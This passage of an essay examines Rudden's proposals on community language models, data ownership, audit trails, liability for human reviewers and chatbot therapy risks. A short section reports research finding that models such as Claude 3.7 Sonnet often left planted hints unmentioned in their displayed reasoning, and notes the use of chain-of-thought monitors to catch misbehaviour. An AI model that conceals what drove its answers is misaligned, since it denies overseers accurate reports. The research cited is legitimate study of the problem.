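Rudden told The Human Layer that every library should have its own language model, such as one for Harlem and another for Denver, and that librarians should decide what goes into it. She admitted to being "incredibly biased" because she works with librarians a lot. Her reasons are still good, since librarians already choose sources for a community and are trained to work out what somebody really wants to know.

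But a neighbourhood doesn't produce enough text to train a language model from scratch. TinyComma is very small by current standards, yet the first stage of its training used 156 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. Denver's library would have to add local documents to a model that somebody else had trained. Rudden has recognised this, and said in 2023 that people should be able to build their own systems without building their own generative model. With most existing models, the library would inherit the original consent problem. A model like Comma would avoid much of that problem but be somewhat less capable.

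As a working example, Rudden cites Māori people, who she says built a language model for their own language with their elders, on their own servers, and decide whom to invite to use it. She appears to mean Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand best known for software that transcribes spoken Māori. In 2018 it asked the community for recordings, and about 2,500 people read out some 300 hours of phrases in ten days. Consent can work at this scale, but the task is much narrower than a general chatbot's.

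Te Hiku's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, which means guardianship. The organisation says it looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from, and it wants the benefits to return to them. This is closer to Rudden's idea of belongings than to her idea of individuals owning and selling their data, so her best example supports the first proposal over the second.

### Who owns a caregiver's question?

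Rudden uses "interaction data" for the record of how people try to understand something. In Johnson's example, a woman asks why her husband is "acting weird after his accident", while his clinical record says "behavioral dysregulation". Her question shows what she has noticed, which words she uses and what she may be afraid to ask. If many caregivers ask similar questions, a hospital can learn where its explanations fail, and a company can learn to connect ordinary language with clinical terms. The data is therefore useful to patients and also valuable to Bast AI.

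On *And We Feel Fine*, Rudden said that Bast AI and IBM both treat data, and any insights drawn from it, as the property of whoever created them, and that she has lawyers write this into contracts. The rule is clear when an author uploads a book, but much less clear here. The wife typed the question, so she is presumably its creator, but it describes her husband's health, and the rule gives him no claim as its subject. A clinician wrote the record that the software matched to the question. If Bast AI then finds a pattern in a thousand such questions, it is unclear whether the caregivers or the company created that insight. The contract would have to settle this, and it is probably between Bast AI and the hospital, with the wife not a party to it.

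DNA raises the same difficulty. Rudden's co-host, Katie Smith, described agreeing to everything the genetic testing company 23andMe offered, including a report on Alzheimer's disease, which Smith's sister did not want to know about. Smith looked and announced, "we don't have Alzheimer's". A sibling's test can't settle that, but it changes the odds, so the report Smith agreed to also revealed something about the sister. Rudden said 23andMe had obtained consent but failed to foresee ownership. She has a point, because the company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and the data would have been harder to sell with the business if customers had owned it outright. But ownership would not have helped the sister, because Smith could still have ordered the report.

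The library proposal also needs an answer to this. Rudden wants AI systems to store people's questions so that people can control and learn from them, and she advised librarians to display a Zen riddle on a screen to draw people in and find out what they ask. Librarians have traditionally kept their patrons' reading private, and most American states have laws to keep library records confidential. A log of questions to a library's chatbot would often reveal more than a list of borrowed books. A library could let each user keep or delete their own log and give staff only totals, which would preserve most of what Rudden wants from interaction data without anyone having to decide who owns it.

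## Who answers for what an AI system says

When something goes wrong with a chatbot, logs of what people asked and what it answered become evidence. Rudden's third complaint is that companies escape responsibility because little of this evidence shows why a system gave the answer it did. The argument goes back to her book, and in their March 2025 article Rudden and Boinodiris quote a line from its fifth chapter: with an "end of opacity or ambiguity", people "can hold corporations responsible for their impact".

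To illustrate, she told Rasmus a story in which a company's AI rejects a supplier's application and the supplier's lawyer writes to ask why. The internal auditor can get only a confidence score and a chart of which inputs counted most. "That's not an answer," the auditor says. "That's a description of an answer." The supplier can't tell whether the software misread a form or applied a bad rule, so it doesn't know whom to blame. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a related moral wrong, in which people obscure their responsibility for the results of their decisions by inserting technology into them.

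Opacity doesn't always protect a company, though. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline responsible, as Weaver (2025) recounts in *The accountability paradox*. The customer only had to show that the airline's website had misled him, so nobody had to explain the model. Opacity is a bigger obstacle for someone like the rejected supplier, who has to find out what went wrong in a decision before challenging it.

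### Audits, contracts and authority

Rudden and Boinodiris want organisations to appoint leaders with the budget and authority to audit AI systems, including purchased ones. Contracts should require vendors to prove that their AI meets the buyer's standards, and should let the buyer spot-check it. They also want responsibility to match authority, and give an intern piloting a $1 million system as an example of a mismatch.

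A spot check has to be fairly large to be useful. If a system gets 2% of its answers wrong, a buyer who checks 50 has about a one in three chance of seeing no errors. Checking 150 reduces that chance to about one in twenty. The contract also has to specify a remedy if the vendor fails, such as a refund or a right to suspend the system. Many contracts instead limit the vendor's liability. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that these limits distance AI companies from the harm they cause and make injured people less likely to recover anything. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, but a small clinic with a standard subscription probably couldn't.

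Authority seems the most important part of the proposal, because a leader who can audit a system but can't switch it off can only report what the audit finds.

By August 2026 Rudden, now writing alone, put less faith in audits. In her article on lasting AI deployment, she grants that audit tools catch problems but warns that "you cannot audit your way out" of a system that doesn't show its work. This is compatible with the earlier proposal, because a spot check can show that 2% of answers are wrong without showing why. Her argument also favours the kind of system she sells over the tools she criticises.

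### Liability laundering

A "human in the loop" is a person who reviews or takes part in a decision that software would otherwise make alone. Show notes to a mid-2026 podcast interview with Rudden use the phrase "liability laundering" for cases where this person serves as the company's safeguard but is overworked and takes the blame. The phrase may be the podcast's rather than hers. The closest passage in her own writing is in Enterprise AI World, where she describes a clinician who can't explain her software's recommendation and an executive who loses sleep over "AI-driven decisions she can't audit".

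Others have made the same criticism. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury predicted that companies would employ some people as "meat shields", to be accountable for the AI systems they supervise (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft its discharge summaries. A doctor has cut a patient's dose of blood-pressure tablets from 100 mg to 50 mg because they made her dizzy, but the draft copies the 100 mg dose from an earlier letter. A clinician approves the draft, and the patient goes home on 100 mg and falls.

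The clinician could have caught the error by opening the medication chart. A pharmacist might have caught it too, or the patient, if someone had gone through the summary with her. But the vendor and the hospital had more power to prevent it. The vendor could have made the software copy doses from the current chart, or flag any conflict between documents. The hospital could have tested the software on old records before using it on patients. The hospital also decided how many summaries the clinician had to approve each day.

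Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI-written drafts for patients each week, and 2% of them, or four, contain a serious error. If she catches three, one goes out every week under her name. If the vendor then halves the error rate, she will have only two bad drafts a week to find and may well start to check less carefully. If she catches just one of them, one still goes out each week, and the patients are no safer than before.

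Pilots face this problem as well. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. Its autothrottle malfunctioned, and the pilots, who were used to a reliable system, did not check the engine instruments for minutes. By the time the autopilot switched off, they had lost track of what the plane was doing and could not pull out of the dive.

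### When human review works

Lawmakers often require human review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies in the United States call for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as "quickly becoming the default answer" for AI in American government.

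Crootof and colleagues think regulators often add a person to make up for something software does badly, without asking whether a person can do that job in that setting. Their remedy is to decide what the person is for and then regulate the people and machines together, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors. A reviewer may be there to correct errors, give reasons, slow the process down or bear liability. In the discharge example, the hospital asked its clinician to correct errors but gave her working conditions suited only to bearing liability.

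The design of the review matters too. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish three setups: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and repeated interaction between person and program. Approving a finished summary is a single action at the end. A clinician who could ask where the dose came from and have the draft redone would be much better placed to find the mistake. Tschider would go further and shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape the product.

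Review is still useful, because a clinician may know things that the record doesn't contain, such as what the patient told her that morning. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

Review can work well when an organisation plans for it, as in a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest, instead of the usual two for every scan. The radiologists found more cancers than in ordinary screening, with 44% fewer readings. They were trained to read these scans, and the software let them spend more of their time on the riskiest ones.

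The discharge clinician needs the current chart beside the draft, enough time to compare them, and the power to reject the draft or have the tool withdrawn. If she has all three and still doesn't compare them, it seems fair to hold her partly responsible. MedCity News' *Healthcare and AI are in Need of Relationship Counseling* (2026) poses much the same test for clinical AI, which is whether responsibility, authority and accountability stay aligned.

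### Users nobody planned for

Nobody reviews most chatbot conversations. In Enterprise AI World's *The Users We Didn't Plan For*, Rudden writes about people who use ChatGPT as their therapist. She accepts that AI companies didn't market it for this, but calls the use "inevitable" because therapy is expensive, waiting lists last for months and a chatbot always replies. She also thinks it can do some good, because many of these people are describing their troubles for the first time. But she worries that they come to experience the chatbot as a relationship that replaces other people.

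Rudden criticizes companies for building products that encourage this attachment without the "safeguards, training, ethics, or accountability" of real therapy. Her criticism implies that a company owes these things to any users it could have predicted, whether or not it planned for them.

The column is more specific about software for clinics. It says a doctor should be able to explain a recommendation in court, an audit trail should show the evidence behind it, and a patient should see why the software suggested one therapy over another. These requirements are sensible, but they help patients who already have a clinician. Someone alone with a chatbot needs it to recognise a crisis and, perhaps, to bring in a person. Partnership on AI's *When a chatbot becomes your therapist* describes a meeting where AI companies and mental health organisations discussed whether chatbots should do that.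 The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* points out that the answer depends partly on what the chatbot is. If it is therapy, the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician, but if it is more like a friend, it's much less clear who that person would be.

Whether companies could have predicted this use is also a legal question. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In its formal reply in November 2025, OpenAI blamed his misuse of the product and included "unforeseeable" use among its defences. Rudden has the stronger argument about the general pattern. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But that estimate came after the boy's death, so it doesn't establish what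 the company knew at the time.

The parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company had a record while he was alive but no one whose job was to act on it, a problem that better provenance would not have fixed. Character.AI, which runs chatbot companions, settled a similar case with the family of fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III, so that case produced no ruling on what a company owes such users.

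### Displayed reasoning and records of sources

Many chatbots now show a chain of thought, a written series of steps that the model produces before its answer. In an August 2026 article, Rudden argues against buying AI systems for this feature. She writes that the deployment that lasts will be one whose foundations can "hold the trail", not the one with "the best reasoning-display screen". She told Rasmus that such a trail contains every source document, every version of the ontology, the passages the system retrieved and each step it took, all saved the way a financial system saves transactions.

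In the discharge example, the chain of thought might read "I checked the current medications and found 100 mg". But the clinician, or later a court, could use the record to show that the figure came from the March letter and that the software never opened the medication chart.

Research largely supports her distrust of the reasoning that models display. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that such rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model. *When AI cannot reliably explain itself*, an account of the evidence by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes models that make a mistake in their written steps but still reach the right answer, because they correct it internally without changing the text. A model may also recall an answer from its training and write out a calculation it didn't need.

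In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions to see whether models would acknowledge using them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old. Later that year, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor reading the chain of thought caught misbehaviour much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Written reasoning is therefore useful for spotting trouble, but a hospital still couldn't rely on it to explain one patient's dose.

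Rudden hasn't always been clear about the distinction. In her therapy column, she asks for AI that "shows its reasoning chain", and a buyer could easily take that as a request for the screen she later dismissed. She seems to have meant that the AI should show the evidence and the facts about the patient. She told Rasmus that Bast AI's logs don't use the word "reasoning" and instead list operations such as retrieving, comparing and ranking.

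Her alternative has a milder version of the same weakness. When a language model phrases the reply, the log can show which passages the model received but not how it used them. A reader can still compare the passages with the answer without knowing what happened inside the model, but people have to make that comparison. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports an experiment in which people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and trusted them less when they had checked the citations.

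### Who pays

Even a perfect record would show only that the software used an old letter, not who should compensate the patient who fell. The vendor, the hospital and the clinician could still argue about whose fault that was. The Air Canada case shows that finding an error is separate from deciding who is liable for it. The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's correct policy, so the customer could have discovered the error, but the tribunal still made the airline pay.

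The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case. According to AIhub, the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal has also pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act to 2027–2028, although Rudden was still citing an August 2026 deadline in May. But new EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, if a company does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court will presume that the product was defective.

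A rule like that gives companies a reason to keep the records Rudden wants. Without such a rule, their incentive is weaker than she suggests, because a detailed record can also help their opponents in a lawsuit. She cites the order that made OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified conversations in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* as a sign of what courts will demand. But those conversations show what ChatGPT told people, and a company can store them without being able to trace any answer to its source.

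### Whose map becomes the standard

A record also depends on the categories chosen for it. Suppose the hospital's ontology of incidents includes "software error" and "clinician oversight" but not "too many summaries to check". Every approved mistake will then count as a failure by the software or the clinician. Even if every entry is accurate, the record could shift liability away from the managers who set her workload, because they won't appear in it.

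This is a practical example of the political problem Johnson sees in making one map the standard. He would still "much rather make an intentional choice about what knowledge matters" than make none, and he suggests comparing the views of people in different positions. Rudden prefers many maps to one, and would also use them to examine the same material in terms of patient safety, regulation or cost.

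Johnson is right that leaving out an explicit map doesn't make a system neutral. Without one, a language model tends to use words as they are most often used in its training text, and nobody at the hospital chose that. But a deliberate choice can be harder to challenge, because it carries the institution's authority and shapes every later record. Consulting clinicians and patients helps only if they can change the categories afterwards. In this hospital, the clinician would need the power to add "too many summaries to check" to the list, even if her managers would rather she didn't.
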